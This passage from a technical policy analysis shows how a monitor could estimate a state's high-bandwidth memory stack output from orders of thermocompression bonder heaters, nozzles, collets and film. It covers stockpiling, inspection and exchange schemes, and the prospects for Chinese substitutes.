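Film orders give a narrower range than heater orders. At the yields considered earlier, a square meter of film is enough for 177 to 532 good 12-high stacks, so an order for 2,100 square meters of wafer-sized pieces would mean between 370,000 and 1.1 million stacks. This range lies entirely within the range from heaters, so for a factory that uses film, heater orders add little to the estimate. They are still useful for checking that the monitor hasn't missed a film supplier.

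### What else the bonders make

The share h may not be close to 1, because TC bonders have several uses besides making HBM, and some of these are growing.

The largest is probably the packaging of AI processors. In 2.5D packaging, a factory mounts the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on a base that connects them. Besi says its 8800 machine can handle both stacked and side-by-side dies. According to Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for more than 50 chip-to-substrate bonding tools* (2026), packaging companies ordered all of the ASMPT tools for AI computing chips. Chiang reports that Hanmi showed five systems for 2.5D packaging in October 2026. Hanmi had already begun supplying a production line at a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, according to ETNews' *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급* (2026).

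But processor packaging takes far fewer bonds than stacking does. Eight 12-high stacks need 96 bonds, and mounting them next to one processor needs nine more, eight for the stacks and one for the processor. If a state makes all the HBM for its own AI chips and uses TC bonders for both jobs, h is 96/105, or 91%, and the monitor could almost ignore the packaging.

The picture changes if the state has a stockpile of imported stacks. Mounting the 13 million Samsung stacks that AI Frontiers says Chinese companies bought, together with some 1.6 million processors, would take at least 14.6 million placements. That is more than the 12 million bonds in the worked example. A factory that mounted all of these in one year would wear out as many heaters as one that made 1.2 million 12-high stacks, without having made any HBM. If the state made a million stacks in the same year, h would be about 45%. (Some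 of the 13 million stacks must already be in finished chips, and a packaging line can melt the joints in an oven instead, so the real effect should be smaller.)

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) is a planned product that stacks chips of flash, the memory used for storage, much as HBM stacks DRAM. It takes as many bonds per layer as HBM. 장 (2026), in *HBF 시장 노리는 후공정 장비업계…국내외 기업 모두 참전*, quotes an equipment maker as saying that the bonders for the two are fundamentally the same and that some customization would be enough. SanDisk, the American company leading the work, is aiming for 16 layers in the first generation. It planned to have first samples in the second half of 2026, and Hanmi was preparing to deliver its first HBF bonders in the same period.

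If the factory in the example also made 250,000 flash stacks of 16 layers, it would need another 4 million bonds, and h would fall to 75%. A monitor can probably leave HBF out for 2026, since a few samples won't wear out many heaters. By 2028 it might be one of the main sources of error, at least for a company such as SK hynix that makes both kinds of memory and is working with SanDisk on the standard.

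DKSH also names DDR5, the current standard for ordinary computer memory, as a source of demand for Hanmi's TC bonders, but gives no quantities.

The monitor can estimate h from the type of machine a part fits. *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), a Kulicke & Soffa presentation, separates bonders that place dies on a whole wafer from bonders that place them on a package base. HBM makers used the wafer type because they build the stacks on a wafer of base dies. All 50-odd machines in ASMPT's order are the package-base type, so h should be close to zero for heaters that fit only those machines. Heaters for the wafer type are harder to assign because Kulicke & Soffa also offered that machine for 2.5D work. For these heaters, the buyer's business and the size of the nozzles are better clues than the machine type.

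It matters that h is a share of bonds and not of machines. A packaging company may own fifty bonders and place one large die every half-minute, while a memory maker with twenty keeps them stacking thin dies around the clock. With 50 machines in one use and 20 in the other, a monitor who counted machines would set h at 29%. If the packaging machines made 120 bonds an hour each and the memory machines 700, the true figure would be 70%. (These speeds are invented.)

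### A ceiling from the number of machines

A factory can't make more bonds than its machines have time for. This gives an upper limit that doesn't depend on part life:

maximum S = B × r × t/b

B is the number of bonders, r is the number of bonds each can make per hour, and t is the number of hours each can run per year.

Besi says its machine, which has two bond heads, can bond "up to 1,000" dies an hour, with uptime above 95%. At 1,000 an hour for 95% of the year, one machine could make 8.3 million bonds, enough for 694,000 12-high stacks if none were lost. Two machines could make 1.39 million stacks. If the monitor knew that the factory in the example had two of these machines, it could cut the top of its range from 2.9 million stacks to 1.4 million.

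The number of machines also limits the estimate of part life. Two machines can make at most 16.6 million bonds in a year. If they used up 26 heaters in that year, the heaters lasted no more than about 640,000 bonds on average, which rules out most of the assumed range of 200,000 to 2 million. The limit is useful here because the factory uses its bonders heavily. If ten machines had used the same 26 heaters, the limit would be 3.2 million bonds per heater, which is above the assumed range and would not narrow it.

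Most real factories are probably more like the second case. If China makes 7 million good 8-high stacks in 2026, at 11.4 bonds each, it needs about 80 million bonds. Ten Besi machines at full speed could make them. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that SK hynix alone was likely to order roughly 100 more TC bonders for HBM4. At 1,000 bonds an hour, 100 bonders could make 69 million 12-high stacks a year, enough for more than 8 million AI chips with eight stacks each. SK hynix may be planning for that much growth, but more likely it expects each machine to make far fewer than 1,000 bonds an hour.

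No HBM maker seems to publish how fast its bonders run in production. Material published by the machine makers shows several reasons why production should be slower than the brochure rate.

**Some quoted speeds leave out the heating.** In a 2016 presentation, Kulicke & Soffa gave a "sprint" speed of 3,000 dies an hour for a bonder with two heads, but only 1,236 an hour (41%) with film. In its film example, heating took 40% of the cycle and cooling 31%, leaving 29% for picking up, moving and aligning the die. At 1,236 an hour, each head needs 5.8 seconds per bond, and 29% of that is 1.7 seconds, close to the 1.5 seconds the company gives for a cycle without heating. The sprint speed thus seems to describe how fast the machine can move, but a film line is limited mainly by heating and cooling.

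**Stacking thin dies may need a slower recipe.** Kulicke & Soffa notes that keeping bubbles out of the film requires a carefully controlled rise in temperature. A speed measured on a single layer of thicker dies would not apply to the twelfth layer of a stack. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3* gives a range of 500 to 1,000 dies an hour for advanced TC bonders in general, and says the numbers vary widely with the accuracy required.

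**A machine can be ready to run but idle.** Uptime normally means the share of time a machine is fit to run, so a bonder that waits all afternoon for wafers can still have an uptime of 95%. The cleaning stops that Leung and colleagues describe would also reduce output, even if the machine never broke down.

**Some of the bonders ordered prove unsuitable for the product.** Patel and colleagues report that a batch of ASMPT bonders that SK hynix ordered in autumn 2024 didn't work for its 12-high HBM3E. They also report that Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's factories in April 2025 during a dispute over orders. They think that without the engineers, SK hynix would have been unable to ship its main products within months, if not weeks. The engineers returned after SK hynix placed a small order, but while they were away, the number of bonders was a poor guide to what the factories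 would be able to make.

These reasons can easily add up to a factor of five or more. A machine that made 360 bonds an hour for half the year would produce 1.6 million bonds, a fifth of the maximum implied by Besi's figures. China's 80 million bonds would then take about 51 machines instead of ten.

For the ceiling, though, the monitor should use the fastest speed that the process could plausibly reach, not the slower one, because a ceiling is only useful if the factory can't exceed it. That speed has been rising. Kulicke & Soffa found a way to hand over film-covered dies at 150 °C instead of 80 °C, which raised the output of its two-head bonder from 1,236 an hour to 1,726. The smaller temperature swing might also mean that the factory needs fewer heaters per stack. The company expected eventually to exceed 2,500 an hour without film and with the flux printed on the surface below instead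 of on each die. Eitan says that ASMPT's next bond-head heaters will heat and cool faster still.

Bonding speed depends as much on the process as on the machine. In MR-MUF the bonder can spend less time on each die, and Patel and colleagues call it far more productive than TC-NCF. According to TrendForce, Hanmi's bonders can support either process, so a monitor can't determine which speed to use from the model number alone.

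The number of machines is also uncertain, because bonder makers often announce a contract's value but not the quantity. Hong (2026) reports in *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order* that observers estimated about 15 bonders by assuming a price of roughly 3 billion won each. At the 4 billion won that SK hynix reportedly paid ASMPT for each of seven machines, the same contract would buy only 11. Smaller contracts may not be disclosed at all. Hanmi's contract with the Taiwanese manufacturer was apparently just below the size at which South Korean rules require disclosure.

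B also has to include every working bonder the factory already owns, not just the year's purchases. Hanmi's sales fell 65.5% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, which Hong attributes largely to customers delaying orders and deliveries while they moved to HBM4. Their existing machines could keep stacking dies during that time, and would have kept wearing out heaters.

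## Allowing for stockpiles

Orders match use only while a factory's stock of spares stays level. A factory that buys ahead misleads a monitor, because its orders first rise without any extra output, and later its output continues with hardly any orders. The formula for stacks corrects for this by subtracting the rise in stock, ΔI, but an outsider can seldom see the stock. The size of the problem depends on how easily a state could store several years of supplies. Heaters and nozzles would be very easy to store for that long, but film would spoil.

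### What a hoard would take

The factory in the worked example makes 1 million 12-high stacks a year. A cautious stockpiler would plan for parts that wear out quickly, so the table uses the shortest life assumed for each part. The film figure assumes no losses on the line.

The prices are invented: $5,000 for a heater, $500 for a nozzle, $30 for a collet and $500 for a square meter of film. The packed volumes are also guesses, at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 liters for the three parts and 0.3 liters for a square meter of film with its protective sheets. (Watlow's bare test heater took up less than a cubic centimeter, so most of the volume is packaging.)

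| Item | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaters | 60; 30 liters; $0.30 million | 180; 90 liters; $0.90 million | 300; 150 liters; $1.50 million |
| Nozzles | 240; 24 liters; $0.12 million | 720; 72 liters; $0.36 million | 1,200; 120 liters; $0.60 million |
| Collets | 6,000; 120 liters; $0.18 million | 18,000; 360 liters; $0.54 million | 30,000; 600 liters; $0.90 million |
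| Film | 1,700 m²; 510 liters; $0.85 million | 5,100 m²; 1,530 liters; $2.55 million | 8,500 m²; 2,550 liters; $4.25 million |
| Total | 684 liters; $1.45 million | 2,052 liters; $4.35 million | 3,420 liters; $7.25 million |

A five-year supply of all the wear parts and consumables would fill about a tenth of a 20-foot shipping container. The heaters, nozzles and collets alone would cost $3 million, about the price of one and a half Hanmi bonders at the reported 3 billion won each.

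The stacks are worth far more than the parts. AI Frontiers values 7 million older Samsung stacks at over $1 billion, or at least $143 each, so five years of output would be worth more than $700 million. Even at ten times the assumed price per part, the five-year stockpile of parts would cost about 4% of that.

The stockpile might also last much longer than planned. At Watlow's mean life of 460,000 bonds per heater, 300 heaters would last for 138 million bonds, or eleven and a half years of production.

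Unused bonders are also a stockpile of parts. Twenty spare machines with two heads each contain 40 heaters, enough for a year and a half of the example's output at Watlow's mean. If a factory took heaters from these machines, the replacements would not appear in its orders for spare parts.

### What keeps and what expires

Heaters should keep for many years at room temperature. Aluminum nitride can react with moisture, though slowly in a dense ceramic, and metal contacts can tarnish, so a careful owner would seal the heaters in bags with a drying agent. Stored heaters are more likely to become obsolete than to deteriorate, because the factory may replace its bonders with a model that takes a different heater. A hoarder can avoid this by keeping the old bonders. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, think Chinese factories can run older bonding systems more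 slowly without much effect on cost.

Ceramic nozzles keep equally well, but a new die size can make them worthless. If the die changed after two years, three-fifths of a five-year stockpile would be left over, or 720 nozzles and 18,000 collets. At the assumed prices, that is a loss of $900,000, which a state might willingly accept as insurance. It could reduce the loss by storing nozzle blanks and cutting them to size later. CXMT faces this risk because it reportedly moved to HBM3E in 2026, although it isn't clear whether its die size changed.

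Rubber collet tips age even in storage, because oxygen, ozone, heat and light slowly harden or crack them. The international standard ISO 2230 recommends initial storage limits of five to ten years, depending on the type of rubber, for parts kept cool and dark. A five-year stockpile is therefore feasible, though a slightly hardened tip may scratch or crack a die 50 micrometers thick. Carbide and ceramic tips don't age this way.

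If film keeps for only six to twelve months in cold storage, as packaging epoxies generally do, the three-year and five-year columns in the table don't apply to it as they do to the other items. A factory could hold up to a year's supply by always using the oldest rolls first, but once deliveries stopped it would have to use the film within the year or risk bad joints. A state with five years of heaters and no new source of film could therefore run a film line for only one year. Domestic substitutes or a switch to a process that needs no film would remove this limit.

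### What Chinese companies have stockpiled

CSIS describes stockpiling as the first tactic China has repeatedly used against export controls. Huawei, for example, acquired several years' supply of critical US chips before the United States tightened its restrictions in 2020.

The largest known case of HBM stockpiling is Chinese companies' purchase of finished stacks. According to CSIS, massive stockpiling had begun by early August 2024, days after Reuters reported that new controls would probably cover HBM. Chinese companies had already provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year, according to Reuters figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies are stockpiling HBM2E chips ahead of new U.S. export rules*. The United States announced the rule on December 2 and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million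 stacks to China between those dates.

That is as many stacks as AI Frontiers expects China to make in 2026, and three and a half times the 2 million that Patel and colleagues forecast for CXMT that year. Some of the 7 million may have left before the announcement, because Patel and colleagues also write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter".

The sources also disagree about the total. AI Frontiers counts 13 million stacks from Samsung alone, including 6 million from before the announcement. Patel and colleagues count 11.4 million from Samsung and reach 13 million only by adding other suppliers and routes. Their account is more detailed, so Samsung's share was probably below 13 million. A source in Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* said in August 2024 that the quantity was hard to estimate.

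Chinese companies have hoarded machines as well. The Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* describes a surge in China's imports from the Netherlands in 2023, as chipmakers rushed to buy the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing circuit patterns on wafers. The surge showed up in national trade figures because each machine costs tens of millions of euros. Five years of heaters for the example factory would cost less than a tenth as much as one machine, so a rush to buy heaters would not be visible in those figures.

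CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for HBM in February 2024, ten months before the rule, after American commentators suggested such equipment might be the next target. Patel and colleagues say it stockpiled "years of tools" that year because it expected the US to put it on a trade blacklist, which didn't happen. In September 2026, 自由時報's *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that CXMT and the flash maker YMTC had bought enough ASML machines for three years of expansion.

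There is less information about bonders. TrendForce's *Memory Boom in China Reportedly Spurs Opportunities for Korean Makers Hanmi, SEMES* (2025) cites a Korean report that Hanmi supplied TC bonders to Chinese customers in 2024. *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025), also from TrendForce, cites Chinese media reports from May 2025 that Hanmi had told Chinese customers it would stop supplying them. If the rumor was true, those customers had good reason to order spare heaters while they could.

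The most direct report of hoarded spares, from early 2023, concerns chipmaking in general. Pan reported in *Tech war* that Chinese chip companies were scrambling to stockpile equipment, spare parts and materials before the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed on tighter controls. They could keep buying for years afterwards. McGuire (2025) told a congressional hearing that advanced Chinese chip factories still had access to tools, components and servicing from US allies.

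The motive to stockpile grew stronger in 2026. The *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have U.S. officials press allied governments to require licenses for exports to certain Chinese factories and for servicing equipment there, and to deny those licenses as a matter of policy. TrendForce expects that Chinese factories may respond by building up spare parts, but does not report that they have done so.

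We can therefore only infer whether CXMT has stockpiled bonder parts. But a company that buys years' worth of machines costing millions would be careless not to stock up on heaters costing thousands. A monitor should assume that CXMT has at least a year or two of spare heaters and nozzles until it learns otherwise.

### How a hoard distorts the estimate

Suppose the example factory has four bonders and starts with no spares. It expects new controls in year 2 and orders four times as many heaters as usual. Later it increases its output by half. The heaters last for Watlow's mean lifetime, so a million stacks use up 26 heaters. For the film column, suppose also that the factory can't store film for long.

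| Year | True output (million stacks) | Heaters used | Heaters ordered (per bonder) | Spare heaters at year's end | Film ordered (m²) | Output inferred from heater orders (million stacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 26 | 26 (6.5) | 0 | 1,700 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 26 | 104 (26) | 78 | 1,700 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 26 | 10 (2.5) | 62 | 1,700 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 39 | 10 (2.5) | 33 | 2,550 | 0.38 |
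| 5 | 1.5 | 39 | 10 (2.5) | 4 | 2,550 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 39 | 39 (9.8) | 4 | 2,550 | 1.5 |

A monitor that began watching in year 3 would infer that the factory had made 1.15 million stacks over three years, when it had made 4 million. The monitor would also miss the expansion in year 4. If it knew about the orders in year 2 but not about the stockpile, it would see orders fall by 90% and might conclude that export controls had worked.

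Over all six years, the heater orders imply 7.65 million stacks, against a true total of 7.5 million. The difference comes from the four heaters still in storage. A long record corrects for a stockpile that is built up and used up within it, but heaters can be stored for longer than most agreements have existed.

Comparing heater orders with film orders reveals the stockpile much sooner. In year 2, heater orders quadruple while film orders stay flat, so the factory is probably storing heaters. In years 3 to 5, heater orders are low while film orders hold steady and then rise, so it is probably using them up. A longer-lasting heater design could also explain the fall, but not the jump before it. If the factory is preparing for controls on all its parts, nozzle and collet orders should jump at the same time.

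The number of machines can also reveal a stockpile. At the Besi machine's brochure speed, four bonders could make about 33 million bonds a year and wear out 72 heaters. If the factory ordered 104, at least 32 must have gone into storage. That conclusion depends on how long heaters last. If they lasted only 200,000 bonds, the same machines could wear out 166 in a year, and an order for 104 would not show stockpiling.

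Huawei's AI processors show the same pattern on a large scale. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. In November 2024, according to CSIS, the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China. Yet Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 AI chips in 2025, up from 507,000 in 2024. An analyst who counted only TSMC's deliveries would have reported a collapse in a year when shipments rose by 59%. (The Chinese manufacturer SMIC supplied some of the dies, but Patel and colleagues say that output would have been much lower without the TSMC stock.)

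ASML's sales to China may be in the falling phase now. The Next Web reports that China provided 33% of the company's revenue in 2025 and that ASML expects about 20% in 2026. If CXMT and YMTC already own the machines for three years of expansion, their purchases can fall while their capacity grows. The share could also fall because ASML is selling more elsewhere, or because Chinese factories are buying local machines, which Fortune (2025) reports Beijing has encouraged them to do.

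### Counting spares at the start of an agreement

The obvious remedy is to count the spares when an agreement begins. The state would declare all its heaters and nozzles, including those inside idle bonders, and inspectors would record each part's serial number. A second count a year later would show the change in stock directly.

The International Atomic Energy Agency starts its nuclear inspections in a similar way, and its experience shows the main weakness, which is that a declaration can be false. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, but the agency's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. Heaters in an undeclared warehouse leave no such chemical trace, and three hundred of them, at the packed size assumed above, would fit in two large suitcases.

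Suppliers' records offer a partial check on a declared opening inventory. Suppose they show 400 heaters delivered over four years, while the bonders' logs show 69 million bonds. At Watlow's mean lifetime, the factory has worn out 150 heaters and should have 250 left. If it declares 60, then 190 seem to be missing. If the heaters last 200,000 bonds, however, it would have 55 left, and the declaration would look honest. If they last 2 million, it would have about 365. Records are therefore a poor check on an opening inventory until someone has established how long the heaters last.

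### Caps and exchanges

A cap on spares limits how much orders can differ from use. If the example factory is allowed at most two spare heaters per bonder, its stock can't change by more than eight heaters. That could shift a one-year estimate by 31%, but a three-year estimate by only 10%.

The cap has to allow for the spares a factory needs, because a factory with no spare heater loses production whenever one fails. It should also count only bonders in regular use. Otherwise a factory with four working bonders and 36 idle ones could keep 80 spares, enough for three years, in addition to the heaters inside the idle machines. A cap also doesn't help find parts that the state never declared.

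A stricter rule is to supply new heaters only in exchange for worn ones, so that the declared stock can't grow and each delivery corresponds to a heater that has left service. To avoid stopping the line, the factory could fit a spare first and return the worn heater within a month. Heaters for new bonders would need an exception, since they don't replace worn ones.

A factory might return heaters that it had barely used, or break working ones and report them as failures. The supplier could check for this by measuring each heater's electrical resistance, examining its surface and comparing the return date with the delivery date. If the bonder also recorded how many bonds each heater had made, the returns would also show the average part life. This would be more useful than the control on stocks, since uncertainty about part life causes most of the error. A state that already had a secret stockpile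 could still use it at a second site while exchanging heaters honestly at the first.

Equipment suppliers already run exchanges for expensive parts that they can rebuild. Makers of vacuum pumps commonly send a reconditioned pump and take back the worn one, often charging extra if it never arrives. Bond heads would be the natural candidates for such an exchange, but it isn't clear whether any bonder maker offers one. Cracked heaters and worn rubber tips contain little worth rebuilding, so a supplier would probably ask for them back only if a treaty or license condition required it. Exchanging 6,000 collets a year would be tedious and give the monitor little information, and film can't be returned after use.

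An exchange also works only if the supplier may still sell parts. A complete ban on parts and servicing would make production harder, but it would also end the legal orders from which a monitor could estimate output. Buyers would probably rush to stock up before the ban took effect, and AI Frontiers recommends announcing future controls with as little notice as possible to prevent this. A government that cares more about knowing output than limiting it could instead license a small, steady supply of heaters and require buyers to return the worn ones.

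## Making the parts and films locally

A state that can no longer buy heaters and has used up its stockpile can try to make them. These locally made copies (C in the formula for stacks) are harder to count than imports because no exporter or foreign customs office records them. They matter most for China, which has a strong reason to replace foreign parts and a large toolmaking industry to do it with.

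So far China has had little chance to test its own parts on HBM. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. CXMT may have started mass production since then, but a Chinese heater or film can't have a long record on a Chinese HBM line, whatever its seller claims. Huawei, however, is shipping its own HBM without naming a source. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, from January 2026, names two Huawei memory types, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, but outsiders don't know who stacked the dies or on which machines.

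### How hard each item is to copy

Soft collets are the easiest parts to make locally. Ipros' *Resin collet (replaceable)* lists Orte's tips in polyimide, Teflon and Duracon, all ordinary engineering plastics, with vacuum holes as small as 70 micrometers. A workshop with a good milling machine could make something similar. Rubber collets are a little harder to make, because the compound has to stay flat and leave no residue on a very thin die. Micro-Mechanics has a factory in Suzhou, so some of this skill is already in China. Carbide collets and ejector needles need careful grinding, but China mines most of the world's tungsten and has a large carbide tool industry.

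A ceramic nozzle is harder to make because its face has to be very flat. Cerameric's *Ultra-High-Temperature Ceramics (UHTCs)* explains that hard ceramics such as silicon carbide wear out cutting tools and chip at the edges. The company cuts them with a laser guided by a water jet, to a tolerance of 30 micrometers. That is precise enough for the outline but ten times too coarse for the face, which has to stay parallel to within 3 micrometers. A nozzle maker therefore also needs diamond grinding and polishing machines, and an instrument that can measure the result. Chinese ceramics companies should be able to get all of these. SEMI's *Suzhou Kematek, Inc* describes a maker of ceramic components for the chip industry, and Chaozhou Three-Circle makes the fine ceramic tips of wire bonders. It isn't clear whether either makes nozzles for TC bonders.

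The pulse heater is made of a ceramic that is difficult to produce, with an electrical element sealed inside. *Advanced Ceramic Heaters Improve IC Packaging and System Performance* (2007) gives the usual requirement for packaging as heating at 100 °C per second to between 400 and 500 °C, accurate to 2 °C. Lin reports that Watlow's heater overshot 400 °C by less than 5 °C even at 150 °C per second. According to Tech Briefs, Watlow developed its own ceramic composition and manufacturing process to achieve this. The heating element is also proprietary, and Eurotherm's *ULTRAMIC® Advanced Ceramic Heaters* describes it as "thermally matched", meaning it expands at the same rate as the surrounding ceramic. A copier could use an X-ray to find where the element runs, but not to learn how Watlow fired the ceramic.

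Chinese companies have part of what they need. DirectIndustry's *Hot-pressed Aluminum Nitride Cover Plate Heater* advertises an aluminum nitride plate only 0.75 millimeters thick, half as thick as Watlow's test heaters, and presents it as a first for China. The seller admits to a very high rejection rate because the plates chip and scratch during machining. That rate would be a serious problem for a business but would hardly matter to a state. If nine plates in ten broke, the factory in the worked example would need 260 plates a year to get its 26 heaters.

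Most of China's effort seems to be going into wafer heaters rather than the much smaller heaters used in die bonders. Innovacera's *China Advances in Domestic Production of Ceramic Heaters for Semiconductor Industry* (2025) describes local manufacturers as "striving" to make advanced ceramic heaters, which hold a whole wafer at a precise temperature in machines that deposit and etch thin films. TechInsights' *Critical Subsystems Pedestals/Heaters Summary on the Platform* identifies the largest makers as NGK Insulators and Kyocera of Japan and CoorsTek of the United States. A company that can make a wafer heater has the right material and furnaces for a die-bonder heater, but it still has to show that the smaller part can survive hundreds of thousands of rapid temperature swings.

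Buyers don't always need the original supplier, even for heated tools. Ipros' *Pulse heat heater chip and heater tool* offers American-made tips that fit power supplies from Japan Avionics and other large makers, as a way to save money on consumables. These tips are much simpler than a ceramic heater with a built-in sensor.

A complete bond head is itself a complex machine. Coherent's *Better Thermal Management Improves Semiconductor Packaging* describes one with motors on air bearings that set the die's height to within 1 micrometer, a stage that tilts the die, and a heater and cooler. The head has to measure and adjust temperature, force, position and tilt together while everything in it is expanding. Much of the difficulty in making one is therefore in the control software and calibration, which nobody can copy by measuring a spare part.

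Film may be the hardest consumable to copy well. A toolmaker can measure a nozzle, but chemical analysis of a film shows what it contains, not exactly how the supplier mixed, coated and partly hardened it. Making film also requires a clean coating line that can hold the thickness to within a micrometer. Underfill and molding compound don't need a coating line, only a supply of sufficiently fine filler.

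Several Chinese companies sell related materials. Huahai Chengke told investors in 2023 that its granular molding compound could be used for HBM and had reached the sampling stage, and Darbond sells underfill and die-attach film. Neither fact is evidence of sales to an HBM line, and it isn't clear whether any Chinese company sells HBM-grade non-conductive film. WaferChem, the Taiwanese film maker, would be a closer source than Resonac, but Taiwan has its own export controls.

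### Where the Cerameric heater comes from

One pulse heater is easy to find online, and a monitor might wonder whether it is Chinese. Cerameric lists it under the joint name Cerameric Semixicon. ZoomInfo's *Semixicon* lists an address in Fremont, California, one to ten employees and revenue below $5 million. Semixicon's *Leaders in Wafer Ceramic Chuck Solutions* (2024) describes the company as a "U.S.-based supplier and fabricator" that also duplicates and refurbishes customers' wafer chucks, the plates that hold wafers in place. In a promotional post, Semixicon (2026) says it makes aluminum nitride heaters and quotes a heating rate of up to 200 °C per second, about the rate Colosimo and colleagues needed for good stacks.

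None of this, including the American address, shows where the heater is made. A company with ten employees could machine and assemble heaters in California, but it may well buy the fired ceramic, or the whole heater, from someone else. A customs declaration for an imported batch would have to give the country of origin.

It is just as hard to tell whether other sellers make their parts or resell them. GORGEOUS's *Aluminum Nitride Heater* calls the company a wholesaler in one sentence and a supplier in the next, so its catalog doesn't prove that it makes anything. A monitor who counted such listings could easily count one factory several times.

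### How long a substitute takes to qualify

A chipmaker normally tests a new part or material before relying on it. The times in the table are assumptions, but test schedules set a minimum for some of them. JEDEC's standard reliability tests for chips run for up to 1,000 hours, or six weeks, usually on samples from three production lots. JEDEC also asks chipmakers to give customers 90 days' notice of major changes to a product. A new film stays in the finished stack, so it has to go through both the tests and the notice period. A collet doesn't stay in the stack, so the factory can try one for a few shifts and look for cracked dies.

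Testing a heater takes an intermediate amount of time. The factory can check its temperature in a day, but checking that it lasts for 460,000 bonds takes 53 days at ten seconds per bond. New bonders can take the longest, and even an experienced maker can fail, since some of the ASMPT machines that SK hynix ordered didn't work for its 12-high stacks.

| Item | Hardest requirement | Equipment | Chinese makers | Assumed time to qualify |
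|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber or resin collet | Flat, clean tip that doesn't mark a thin die | Mold or milling machine | Micro-Mechanics' Suzhou factory; probably many others | 2 weeks to 2 months |
| Carbide collet or ejector needle | Smooth tip of exact height | Diamond grinder | Probably many | 2 weeks to 2 months |
| Ceramic nozzle | Face parallel to within 3 micrometers | Diamond grinding and polishing machines | Kematek and Three-Circle have related skills | 1 to 4 months |
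| Pulse heater | Element and ceramic that expand together | Hot press, diamond grinder | Makers of aluminum nitride plates; no confirmed HBM heater | 3 to 9 months |
| Complete bond head | Accuracy of about 1 micrometer under heat and force | Precision motion stages, calibration equipment | PrecisioNext, as part of its bonders | 1 to 2 years |
| HBM-grade film | Even thickness, and a resin that flows before it hardens | Clean coating line | Unclear | 9 months to 2 years |
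| HBM-grade underfill or molding compound | Filler fine enough for 10-micrometer gaps | Mixers and filters | Darbond and Huahai Chengke sell related products | 9 months to 2 years |

These times assume that a factory can still get foreign heaters. If deliveries ended, it could install copies the next day and find their faults during production. It would lose some stacks to those faults, but fewer than if it halted production.

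### Chinese bonders

PrecisioNext, a company in Dongguan, is the Chinese maker closest to a TC bonder for HBM. In May 2025, TrendForce cited EE Times China's judgment that PrecisioNext's Loong series was the country's only contender, but remained unproven in mass production and supported only a few processes, such as TC-NCF. *PrecisioNext Launches New Generation Fluxless TCB Equipment* (2025), a company statement in Photonics Online, announced a newer model, the Loong Advance, that October. It places dies to within 0.5 micrometers and removes oxide with formic acid. The company lists HBM among the machine's uses, but the only customer work it describes is prototyping, for more than ten customers in 2.5D and 3D packaging, optical components "and other fields". It says it delivers a different bonder, for optical modules, in large quantities.

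Journal of Cyber Policy's *Domestic AI Chip Breakthrough*, a promotional article about a packaging test with the Loong, puts the machine's throughput 25% above that of foreign rivals. The article's own figures make this hard to believe for film. A head that cools at 50 °C per second needs 4 seconds to get from 280 to 80 °C. Cooling took about 1.8 seconds of Kulicke & Soffa's 5.8-second film cycle in 2016, so the Loong would have to save more than 2 seconds elsewhere just to match that cycle time. The claim may be true of a process that needs less cooling.

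Some other Chinese bonders are the wrong kind of machine for HBM. *Bonding and HBM equipment situation*, a forum post about Chinese suppliers, describes a flip-chip bonder that places up to 8,000 dies an hour but is accurate only to within 5 micrometers, which is too coarse for HBM. It also mentions a thermocompression bonder from Xinqi, but that machine bonds whole wafers up to 8 inches wide, and HBM makers use 12-inch wafers. A monitor searching for "thermocompression bonder" would find both machines but shouldn't count either.

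SEMI's *上海光键半导体设备有限公司* lists a Shanghai company, founded in 2023, that offers bonders that use a laser for heat. These machines may not need pulse heaters, so a factory that bought a fleet of them could expand its output while its heater orders fell to zero.

China's big equipment makers are also moving into packaging, mostly by adapting machines they already make for wafer processing. 박 (2026), in *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도*, describes three that are doing this: Naura, the country's largest equipment maker; AMEC, which leads in etching; and Huahai Qingke, which specializes in polishing (it is not the Huahai Chengke that makes molding compound). 中金在线's *拓荆科技吕光泉：Hybrid Bonding相关产品已在大规模量产 推进三维IC装备中心建设* (2026) reports that the chairman of Piotech, which makes deposition machines, claims its hybrid bonding products are in large-scale mass production.

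| Company | Equipment | Latest reported stage | Use on an HBM line |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrecisioNext | TC bonder | Prototypes for more than ten customers (2025) | No evidence |
| Naura | Hybrid bonder that places single dies | Customers are starting to use it | Unclear |
| AMEC | Plasma machine for cutting wafers into dies | Major Chinese customers are testing it | Unclear |
| Huahai Qingke | Polishing machine | Delivered to a major Chinese memory maker | Yes |
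| Huahai Qingke | New wafer-thinning machine for advanced memory | First shipment in early 2026 | Unclear |
| Piotech | Hybrid bonding products | Mass production, according to its chairman | Unclear |
| Maxwell | Hybrid bonder | Reportedly developed by January 2026 | Unclear |

The only machine in the table reported to be on an HBM line is a polisher, which has no heater, nozzle or collet. Piotech's claim could refer to machines for flash memory, where hybrid bonding is already common. Brokers' lists are no better as evidence. 周 and 李 (2026), in *半导体设备*, recommend Piotech, Kingsemi and Maxwell as bonding-equipment makers that could profit from CXMT's HBM expansion, but report no orders from CXMT.

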